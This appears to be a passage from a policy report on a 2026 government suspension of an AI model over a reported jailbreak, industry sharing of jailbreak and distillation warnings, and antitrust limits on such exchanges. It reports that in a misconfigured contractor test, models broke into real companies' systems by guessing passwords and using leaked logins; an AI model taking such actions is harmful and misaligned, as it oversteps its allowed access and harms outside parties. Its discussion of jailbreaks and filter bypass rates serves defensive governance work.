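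Amazon had apparently told Anthropic about the report before Jassy spoke to the White House, so simultaneous notice would have had limited benefit. But Anthropic did not know that officials were considering the same report. If Amazon had sent one written version to Anthropic and CAISI together, Anthropic's engineers could have started preparing an answer on Thursday instead of learning of the government's concern on Friday.

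It would probably have helped most if CAISI had independently repeated Amazon's test on Fable 5 and then on several other public models. Anthropic had done at least a basic comparison by the evening of 12 June, three days after launch, so a government team could probably have done one over the weekend. If the other models had produced the same results as Fable 5, officials would have known that withdrawing it would take almost nothing away from attackers. They would still have had to decide whether the jailbreak was a sign of worse problems to come, but they would have had better evidence.

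Officials would have learned little from requiring Amazon to declare its interests, since its investment in Anthropic was public. The requirement would have been more useful for the other five companies. If some were Anthropic's competitors, officials should have given their calls less weight unless they brought their own evidence. A written record of who called, what they reported and what they stood to gain would let an inspector check later how officials weighed the calls.

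A right of reply would have required the government to put its evidence in writing and give Anthropic a fixed time to answer. The length of that time should depend on the danger. If criminals were using a jailbreak to attack a power grid, 90 minutes might be too long, but nobody has reported attackers using Amazon's technique. A day would have been enough for Anthropic to present its comparison and for CAISI to check part of it. This safeguard has limits, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can always argue for keeping its product online.

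Graduated measures would have reduced the damage even if officials had been right about the risk. A reasonable sequence for a jailbreak that nobody is yet exploiting might be:

1. The government sends the developer the technique and asks it to confirm the result within a day.
2. The developer widens its filter at once, accepting that it will block more harmless requests while engineers build a better one.
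3. If the filter fails, the developer limits the affected abilities to verified customers.
4. If that also fails, or the developer refuses, the government orders a suspension with a stated test for lifting it.

Officials could skip steps in an emergency. In June they went almost directly to the fourth step. Lutnick's letter also did not work as a narrower restriction on foreigners. According to Axios, when Amodei pointed out that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

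The government relaxed the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The more dangerous model returned first because officials knew who would be using it. They could have imposed this kind of restriction on 12 June.

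These safeguards would have worked only if officials were willing to be persuaded. If the NSA had already been seeking controls for other reasons, better evidence about one jailbreak might only have delayed the controls.

### The repair

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they went through the model's behaviour with government specialists. An unnamed official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as not good enough, which led to further fixes. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement by the head of security at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that AWS testers had also worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

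The main fix was a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. It does not necessarily contradict the official who said the early changes fell short, since CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong and still wanted this gap closed.

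The 99% figure applies only to single attempts using one technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it can look for repeated attempts like these.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a rate for these false positives, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the benefit. Moussouris had correctly predicted that blocking the technique would inconvenience legitimate users, though she was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block it. In July she published a follow-up titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

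The security benefit was probably small. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. A blocked user may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but it also means the shutdown gave little protection against the technique that prompted it.

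### Anthropic's promises to the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate officials and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publishing them and take part in the clearinghouse that the president ordered on 2 June.
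- It will create teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

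The second commitment addresses the events of June most directly, because officials should now hear about a serious jailbreak from Anthropic before they hear from a competitor. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and it set no specific deadline. It had judged Amazon's finding minor, so it could have kept this promise in June without reporting it. A more useful rule would require developers to report any jailbreak that a credible outsider considers serious, and to include any disagreement they have with that assessment.

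The published commitments bind only Anthropic. The government did not promise in return to put its evidence in writing or to hear a developer's response before acting.

### Whether developers became more or less candid

In July, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the president's order. Developers may offer models for testing up to 30 days before release under that order. The prospect of such limits gives developers a reason to consult officials before a launch, but little reason to report a problem that officials would not otherwise discover.

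The public record since June contains no sign that leading developers stopped talking to the government. After June, Anthropic gave officials advance notice of the HAWK attack, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses in encryption, and OpenAI disclosed Astra's "critical" rating. The encryption reports and the Astra disclosure carried a real risk of restrictions, and the encryption reports led to the request for a pause.

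These cases are weaker evidence of candour than they appear. A developer that has found a flaw in the internet's encryption can hardly keep it from the government, and one planning to sell a powerful model needs officials' goodwill. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate in June, when GPT-5.6 was on hold and its staff were in daily technical discussions with the government. It had also complained that the reviews of its models were unsustainable.

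Developers could most easily stay silent about minor findings. Anthropic saw one treated as an emergency, and any developer's lawyer could conclude that it is safer to fix a small jailbreak quietly than to let an official read about it. Developers might also give competitors less access to test their models, or require them to keep results confidential, if a finding could reach the Treasury Secretary within two days. Anthropic publicly did the opposite by inviting more reports and drafting a severity scale with Amazon, but other companies could become more cautious without announcing it.

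The episode therefore seems to have encouraged developers to report large findings early, and may have discouraged them from reporting small ones. Outsiders have little chance of checking whether it did. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. CAISI could provide better evidence without revealing any technique by publishing how many jailbreaks developers report each quarter at each severity level, and how many of those reports led to restrictions.

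## Exchanging safety information between rival developers

A developer that hesitates to show officials a minor jailbreak may still want to warn its competitors, who could have the same weakness and can't order the developer to withdraw a product. In the early years of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), rivals shared such warnings case by case. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions FMF briefings that alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks found by Anthropic and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Those briefings drew on work the companies were publishing anyway. In March 2025, all the FMF's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange confidential findings as well.

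### How the agreement works

The agreement covers three kinds of information, all specific to the most capable AI models. The last column of this table is an inference from the FMF's definitions.

| Category | What it covers | Probably outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | A flaw that a model finds in accounting software |
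| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and the people behind them | A theft from a developer's payroll system |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to build weapons or acting autonomously | A model's improved essay writing |

An exchange works roughly like this:

1. A company's staff find something and check whether it fits one of the three categories.
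2. The company decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary, so it may keep the finding to itself.
3. It passes the finding through the FMF's confidential channel to the teams at other companies that work on that risk.
4. Those teams may use it only for purposes that the agreement permits.

The members' technical experts and lawyers spent about a year settling the scope and the legal protections. The FMF describes the remaining arrangements only in outline, saying that they keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and keep members within competition law. Its public descriptions do not cover how long recipients may keep a file or whether a sender can choose which members receive it. Being able to choose recipients matters to a company like developer A, which wrote separate reports for B and C so that neither would learn about the other's weakness.

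Only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) take part. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). xAI and Nvidia are not members, although both signed a White House safety commitment alongside four FMF members in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. No Chinese developer is a member, nor are the contractors that test members' models.

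The safety requirement gives members some assurance that recipients will handle a jailbreak carefully. But it also excludes companies with poor safeguards, which may need the warning most. An attacker whom the six members have blocked can try the same technique on those companies' models. The FMF could send them a filter or a brief description of the problem without admitting them to the whole exchange.

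### A jailbreak dataset under a use restriction

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information: improving threat detection, developing models more safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding and repairing vulnerabilities in the recipient's own systems. The list restricts how recipients may use the information, which the Traffic Light Protocol labels do not.

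Suppose A sends B a dataset of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, together with the hacking code that A's model wrote in response. The rules would probably apply as follows:

| What B does with the dataset | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a filter to recognise the prompts | Yes | It strengthens a safeguard |
| Tries the prompts on its next model | Yes | It is a safety evaluation |
| Trains its model to refuse the prompts | Yes | It closes a known safety gap |
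| Trains its model on A's code to make it a better programmer | No | It improves the product's abilities |
| Tells customers that A's model is easy to jailbreak | No | It is marketing |
| Sells the filter to other companies | Unclear | It improves security, but B profits from it |
| Uses the prompts to make its filter block fewer harmless requests | Unclear | It makes the safeguard more accurate and the product more pleasant to use |

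B changes its commercial model in both the third and fourth rows, so the rule can't forbid B from using the data on anything it sells. It has to depend on B's purpose, which A can't see. The unclear cases are likely to arise because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell security services. A sender can settle them in advance by attaching a written condition to the dataset.

A could detect some breaches by hiding an invented ten-digit number in several of the code samples. B has no reason to teach a filter to write that number. If B's public model produces the number when given the lines before it, B almost certainly trained the model on A's code or a leaked copy, since the chance of guessing the number is one in ten billion. If the model doesn't produce the number, B may still have trained it on A's code, because a model may not memorise a sample it saw only a few times, and B could have removed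 or rewritten the marked samples.

Records inside B would be better evidence. B could keep the dataset on a server that only its safety staff can access, and log every training run that reads the data. An independent auditor could check those logs without showing A how B trains its models. The FMF's public accounts mention no audits or penalties for misuse. The White House commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls, so auditors could add this check for the companies that signed it. Duball's list of signatories does not include Amazon or Microsoft.

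Even if B is audited, an engineer there who reads A's code samples will learn how well A's model programs, and may later make product decisions with that in mind. A can prevent this, and the worst misuse of the data, by sending only the prompts. B can train its filter to recognise most of the attacks without the answers.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. In May it called the first year's results promising and wrote that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member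 firms".

The group did not publish how many findings members shared, who sent them, how many led to fixes or how long those fixes took. Its statement would be true whether the six companies had exchanged 300 findings and fixed most of them within a week, or one company had supplied nearly everything and the others had fixed three flaws. The second exchange would be fragile, because a company that gives much more than it receives may eventually stop sharing.

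The most useful missing figure is the number of shared findings that were new to the company receiving them. Warning a member about a jailbreak it already knew about risks a leak for little benefit. The FMF could publish this figure as a yearly total without revealing any technique or identifying the company with the most flaws.

An outside review would also help, because the participants currently judge their own exchange. All six people on the FMF's board work for its members. The FMF's operating revenue rose from $2 million to $3 million in the 2025 financial year, and it had to cover research and best-practice work as well as information sharing.

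In November, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published a rating system for cyber jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four criteria that closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft CJS scale. The announcement includes supporting statements from every member except Meta. The FMF plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. If the ratings prove consistent, the FMF could report how many severe jailbreaks members exchanged, which would be more informative than a total that counts trivial ones equally.

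### Plans to include other developers and governments

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) intends to try sharing safety information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It is also exploring exchanges with governments and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no announcement of a new participant.

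Including governments could make existing members less candid about small jailbreaks, given what happened to Fable 5. The FMF could avoid this by giving agencies a separate channel and letting each member choose which of its findings to send there.

In written testimony for a congressional hearing on 4 June 2026, the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, recommended that the government strengthen existing channels, such as the FMF's exchange and developers' direct contacts with CAISI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. The president had ordered a new clearinghouse two days before the hearing. Meserole also wanted channels to concentrate on a few meaningful warnings.

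He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. The export question matters in practice for the FMF because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Anthropic sent DeepMind's engineers a detailed hacking jailbreak, a lawyer might wonder whether Anthropic had exported controlled technology. Eight days after the hearing, the government used export controls against Anthropic.

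Meserole told the committee that he was not lobbying for particular measures. The guidance he requested would help almost anyone who shares safety information. His preference for existing channels is more self-interested, since the FMF runs one. Companies outside the FMF would gain little from strengthening a channel they can't use.

### Sharing warnings about model copying

The exchange with the clearest commercial benefit concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own large "teacher" models into smaller "student" models that are cheaper to run. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers distillation of someone else's model without permission. Training on A's code samples in the earlier example would be a small case of this.

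Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to share information about attempts to copy their models. It cited anonymous people familiar with the matter, who described an effort to detect copying that violates the companies' terms of service, particularly by Chinese competitors.

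A warning from one developer can help others detect a pattern they would miss alone. Suppose someone trying to copy three developers' models wants a million answers from each and spreads the requests across 1,000 accounts per developer. Each account requests only 1,000 answers, as a busy legitimate customer might. If developer A discovers that its 1,000 accounts use the same small group of internet addresses, it can tell developers B and C to look for those addresses. The companies could find the overlap using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that identifies the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

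The safety argument is that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its protections. Distillation doesn't copy classifiers like Fable 5's. The distilled model may learn some refusals from the original's answers, but its developer can train them away. If the developer then publishes the distilled model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies. Meserole said that foreign rivals could also use distillation to speed up their own AI programmes, and that state-linked hackers could then use the resulting models against the United States.

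*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies' own defences are necessary but not enough, partly because some competing models could have military uses. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both identified the Chinese company DeepSeek as distilling their models. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, but they are also best placed to see suspicious requests.

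The commercial motive is just as clear. A competitor that can buy a model's answers cheaply doesn't have to pay for all the research behind them. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not building a commercial competitor. That distinction is based on business rather than danger, since a university that published a distilled model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards could do more harm than a company that used distillation to improve a customer service chatbot.

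The exchange therefore protects both safety and profits, and how much it protects each depends on what the copier is taking. The case for sharing a warning is strongest if the accounts are extracting skills in hacking or biology, and weakest if the only complaint is that a rival has broken the terms of service. General programming ability falls in between because it is valuable in ordinary products and also useful for hacking. The FMF could require companies to record the safety reason for each warning, which would help an auditor see whether members were using a safety agreement mainly to keep out competitors.

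A mistaken warning could also hurt an innocent customer. If three leading developers all acted on it, a start-up could lose access to their models on the same day without knowing why. Each recipient should therefore check the customer's activity on its own service before closing the account, and offer a way to appeal. Meserole wrote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", which suggests the legal limits were still unclear two months after Bloomberg's report.

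### One faulty test at four developers

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, tests unreleased models for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its tests measures whether a model could help a dishonest employee break into a company's database. Irregular invented a name for the target company and built a simulated network for the model to attack. But the name matched a real domain, and the test environment mistakenly had internet access. In a few runs, models attacked real systems.

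Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository. The developers disclosed their incidents separately:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI, and also tells it about related incidents at other developers |
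| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| By 7 August | Meta has disclosed its incident |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after the Wall Street Journal reports them |

Irregular later said it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, so Google probably knew for about seven weeks before the public did. In August, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* stated that the company had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the list of affected developers was complete.

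The staggered announcements also made one problem look like several. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that four developers independently losing control of their models would raise questions about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier. The evidence fits a badly configured test better, although the models did break into real companies once they had the opportunity. Other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI (2026) announced its Irregular incident together with one at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access.

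### What a joint channel would have changed

A joint channel would not have led to a much faster fix. Irregular ran the environment for all four developers, so it could disable the test itself, and it had done so before Anthropic's announcement. A channel also could not have carried a warning in May, because nobody had noticed the problem yet.

The first developer to discover the problem could have helped the others search their own records by sending them the name of the real domain, which would have revealed nothing about its model. Irregular said that models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 500 random transcripts would have at most about a 5% chance of finding even one case (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). With the domain name, they could search every transcript in minutes.

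A joint statement could also have given the public one count of the victims. Irregular's August account describes attacks on one real domain and a visit to a similarly named site. Google confirmed three affected companies and Anthropic reported three cases of its own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Outsiders can't tell how many of these overlap. The statement might have settled who was responsible, too. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration, but Sabin's source said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the test procedures or how internet access should work.

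However, a joint statement has to wait for its slowest participant. If all four companies had needed to approve it, Anthropic's prompt disclosure might have been delayed until September. Companies writing together could also agree on a version that makes them all look good. A better rule would set a common deadline, perhaps two weeks after the contractor's notice, and let any company disclose its own part sooner. At the deadline, the contractor would publish the cause and the number of affected developers, even if some developers had said nothing.

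The FMF's agreement does not obviously cover such a case. A badly configured test server is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one, though a model's ability to break into a real company could count as a capability of concern. Irregular is not a member, so it would have needed one of its customers to raise the matter. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular mentions the FMF in its account. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents and said it would bring together other developers, independent testers and national AI institutes to improve shared practices.

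### What a shared contractor knows

A contractor that works for several rivals can carry information between them without intending to. CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests involved models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Irregular had tested models before their release. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so its staff can often guess when a customer plans to launch. They can also see how well the model hacks compared with its predecessor. If Irregular told one developer that it had no time for a test this week, that developer might suspect that a rival was about to release a model.

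Transcripts are even more sensitive because they show how an unreleased model plans and carries out a long attack, and a rival could use them as training data. But an investigator may need them to understand an incident, so Irregular has called for companies to agree in advance on how to share such evidence. Supervised viewing would suit these investigations.

Irregular was right to tell OpenAI that other developers had had similar incidents, since this helped OpenAI understand that the test was at fault. But a contractor shouldn't have to decide during an emergency how much it may reveal about one customer to another. Each customer's contract could allow the contractor to share the cause of a shared fault, the dates, the name of the test and any details needed to search the records, but not a model's name, scores or release date without permission.

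Developers should also ask a contractor to keep each customer's files under separate passwords and, where possible, to assign different staff to rival models. This would limit what one careless employee could disclose and what an intruder could steal by breaking into a single account. The people who maintain the common test environment would still see some information about different customers, because they need to know when the same fault affects more than one.

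## Keeping exchanges between rivals within competition law

If a contractor shared by several developers accidentally reveals that one of them is about to launch a model, the others may gain a commercial advantage but also face a legal problem. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what rivals may tell one another, even if nobody mentions prices, because some information makes it easier for them to stop competing.

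Suppose developers A and B both plan to release a model in June. If A launched in March instead, it could win $300 million of business before B caught up. B could do the same to A, so both have a strong reason to hurry. Now suppose they exchange schedules every month. If A moves its launch to March, B sees the change in January and moves its own launch too. Neither can gain a head start by rushing, so both can wait until June. Customers then get the new models three months later than they would have without the exchange, even though neither developer promised to wait.

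Sharing information about costs and capacity can have a similar effect. If A knows that B has no spare computing power, A can raise its prices without losing many customers to B. If A knows B's costs, it can estimate how far B could cut prices in response to a discount from A.

A and B might use the extra three months for safety testing, which is why some people want developers to coordinate their releases. The same exchange could make models safer but leave customers with less choice.

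### How American law judges an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts apply one of two main tests. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", meaning that courts do not consider whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

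Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but the exchange can break the law by itself. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against oil and petrochemical companies that had shared data on staff pay. The court considered how concentrated the industry was and whether the data were current, identified individual companies, and were available to the public. By those standards, a private message about a frontier developer's next launch is risky, because there are few such developers and the message reveals one company's secret plans. A description of a jailbreak is much safer because it doesn't help rivals set prices or plan releases.

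Safety is a weak defence if an exchange restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and which had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Developers who jointly delayed a model would face the same difficulty, since the rule of reason counts benefits to competition, not public safety.

Customers, as well as officials, can sue, and a successful plaintiff normally receives three times the damage suffered. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying users of AI services filed such a case on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation and leaders of the other three publicly responded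 in agreement. The users argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for.

Section 1 requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by rivals does not by itself prove one. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements, which is different from promising to delay a model. But the companies have to pay lawyers even if they win, and private messages about launch dates would give a future plaintiff a much stronger case.

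### What the agencies have said

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, faced a similar problem with cybersecurity, where lawyers were advising companies not to share threat information with competitors. In April 2014 the agencies said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or production plans. They also cited an earlier Electric Power Research Institute plan that let electricity companies exchange security information but barred them from discussing prices, purchasing and future products.

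That reasoning fits a jailbreak warning well, but the agencies have not formally extended it to AI. In December 2024 they withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those urging them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that in August the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security.

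Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, a written statement of whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The department can say it has no present intention of suing, say it will sue, or decline to answer. Felstead wrote in 2025 that frontier developers had not yet asked for a review, possibly because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. In November 2026, antitrust experts were still recommending a review in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*.

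The FMF would be a natural applicant, since its members already have a written agreement that the department could examine. A review takes months, which is too long to wait when an engineer needs to send an urgent warning. But the department could approve a category of warnings in advance, and it publishes its letters, so outsiders would learn more about how the exchange works.

### How European law judges an exchange

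A developer with European customers must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, so A and B's monthly exchange of schedules could count as one even though neither company promised to wait.

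The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges as restrictions "by object", which means officials need not prove any actual harm. These include exchanges of future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A company can infringe the rule merely by receiving such information. If company A tells company B its launch date and B says nothing, the law presumes that B used the information in its own planning. B can rebut this presumption by clearly objecting or reporting the message to the authorities.

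Companies can defend a restrictive exchange under Article 101(3) if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. They would rarely need this defence for sharing a jailbreak. Sharing a launch date would probably restrict competition more than necessary, because B can repair a filter without knowing when A's next model comes out.

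A case about diesel cars shows how a technical discussion can become illegal. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler met regularly to discuss a fluid that removes harmful gases from exhaust. They could build systems that cleaned better than the law required, but they agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and assured one another that they would not compete by going beyond the legal minimum. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, although the companies had not fixed car prices. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also confirmed that some of their cooperation was lawful, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tank.

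Rival developers could make the same mistake with safeguards by agreeing not to build better filters than each other. They may still share a method of testing filters.

### What developers can tell each other

The following examples apply these principles to messages that A might send to B. They are interpretations of the law, and no court has ruled on messages like these between AI developers.

| Message from A to B | Legal concern | Safer approach |
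|---|---|---|
| "Attackers are using this pattern to get past our filter." | Very little, because it is technical and describes a current threat | Send it through the agreed channel |
| "Your public model failed 12 of our 100 biology tests." | Little, if only B receives it | Leave out how A's unreleased model did |
| "Our next model is twice as good at hacking as this one." | It reveals the qualities of a future product | Tell a testing institute, and tell B only about flaws in B's model |
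| "We launch on 14 March." | B can time its own launch to match | Wait until A has announced the date |
| "We have no spare computing power until May." | B can raise prices with less fear of losing customers | Ask for help with a test without explaining why |
| "Safety testing costs us $5 million per model." | It reveals part of A's costs | Let an outside body publish an average |
| "Let's all close this reseller's accounts." | It proposes a joint boycott | Share the evidence and let each company decide |
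| "We'll delay our release if you delay yours." | It offers an agreement to restrict output, which may be illegal per se | Decide alone, or ask the government to require a delay |

The legal risk of a statement also depends on where a company makes it. Lawfare quotes an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Making this statement in a public argument about policy is far less risky than emailing it privately to competitors, who could complete an agreement by replying.

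Felstead examined four ways of organising a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little antitrust risk. If several developers sign a contract to pause whenever any of them finds a dangerous ability, a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output. It is somewhat safer for developers to hire the same auditor and promise to obey its results, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Developers do not break antitrust law by obeying a law that requires them to pause.

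### Running an exchange safely

Suppose developers A, B and C arrange a call about a jailbreak that affects all three. Their lawyers can reduce the competition law risk by agreeing on a written agenda that lists the flaw, the affected public models and possible fixes. A lawyer joins the call and stops anyone who mentions prices, customers or launch plans. If an engineer from C says that C will postpone its next model because of the flaw, B's engineer should object, ask for the objection to go in the minutes, and leave if the discussion continues. The minutes would help B show that it did not take part in an agreement.

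Lawyers also slow these exchanges. Just Security argues that busy researchers may not bother to seek permission if each contact with a competitor needs a legal review. The companies could solve most of this problem with a standard form approved in advance. An engineer could fill in the attack pattern, the affected public model and the suggested fix without consulting anyone, and a lawyer would review anything that didn't fit the form.

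When a recipient needs the commercial information in a finding, it can use a clean team, a small group that receives the material but has no part in pricing, sales or product planning. Companies often use clean teams when negotiating a merger. A clean team might study A's unreleased model to see whether B's filter would work on it, then tell B's engineers only what to change.

Clean teams are harder to organise at an AI developer because its safety experts often advise on whether a model is ready for release. If B's expert learns that A's launch has slipped by two months, she can't forget it when B's managers ask her whether they have time for more testing. B would have to keep her out of launch decisions until A's date was public, or hire outside specialists for the clean team. A small company may have nobody to spare, so A should first consider whether it can remove the commercial details.

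Commercial information becomes safer to share as it ages. A launch date is harmless once the launch has happened, and last year's computing costs are less useful to a competitor than next year's. Jailbreaks are more urgent because attackers may already be using them. A developer can therefore send the technical part of a finding at once and hold back any commercial context until it is out of date.

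An outside body can also collect figures from each company and publish only the total or average. This doesn't hide individual figures if too few companies contribute. If two developers report their testing costs and the published average is $5 million, a developer that spent $3 million can work out that the other spent $7 million. With six contributors, each learns only the total for the other five, although a company that already knows four of those figures can work out the fifth.

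From 1996, American agencies generally did not challenge certain health care surveys if an outside body ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any statistic. Other industries copied these conditions. The agencies withdrew them in 2023, so meeting them no longer guarantees that a survey will go unchallenged, but they are still a sensible starting point.

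Developers can share most technical warnings directly without breaking antitrust law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes too far in arguing that the antitrust risk of direct sharing makes a government or private intermediary necessary. An intermediary also doesn't make a forbidden message lawful. If the FMF's staff passed developer A's launch date to developer B, the effect on competition would be the same as if A had told B itself. An intermediary is most useful when it removes commercially sensitive information before passing a report on.

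### Proposals to change the law

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration, but that uncertainty still discourages it. He suggests restoring the general guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research. The old guidelines had safe harbours for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and for research projects that faced at least three independent competitors. Felstead accepts that these safe harbours would probably not help frontier developers. A new one would therefore have to depend on what companies share rather than on their size.

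Felstead also proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement pay only actual damages if they lose. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, which probably rules out a joint pause. Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary, transparent pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review. The rule-of-reason guarantee requires a contract, so it suits a planned testing project better than an urgent warning.

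The third proposal is a new exemption modelled on the one in the 2015 Act that lets competitors exchange cyber threat information. Felstead discusses a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute, which develops legislative proposals. The draft would protect exchanges of information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" if their purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. Officials could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea. The exemption would help with urgent warnings because companies would not need a contract or prior approval.

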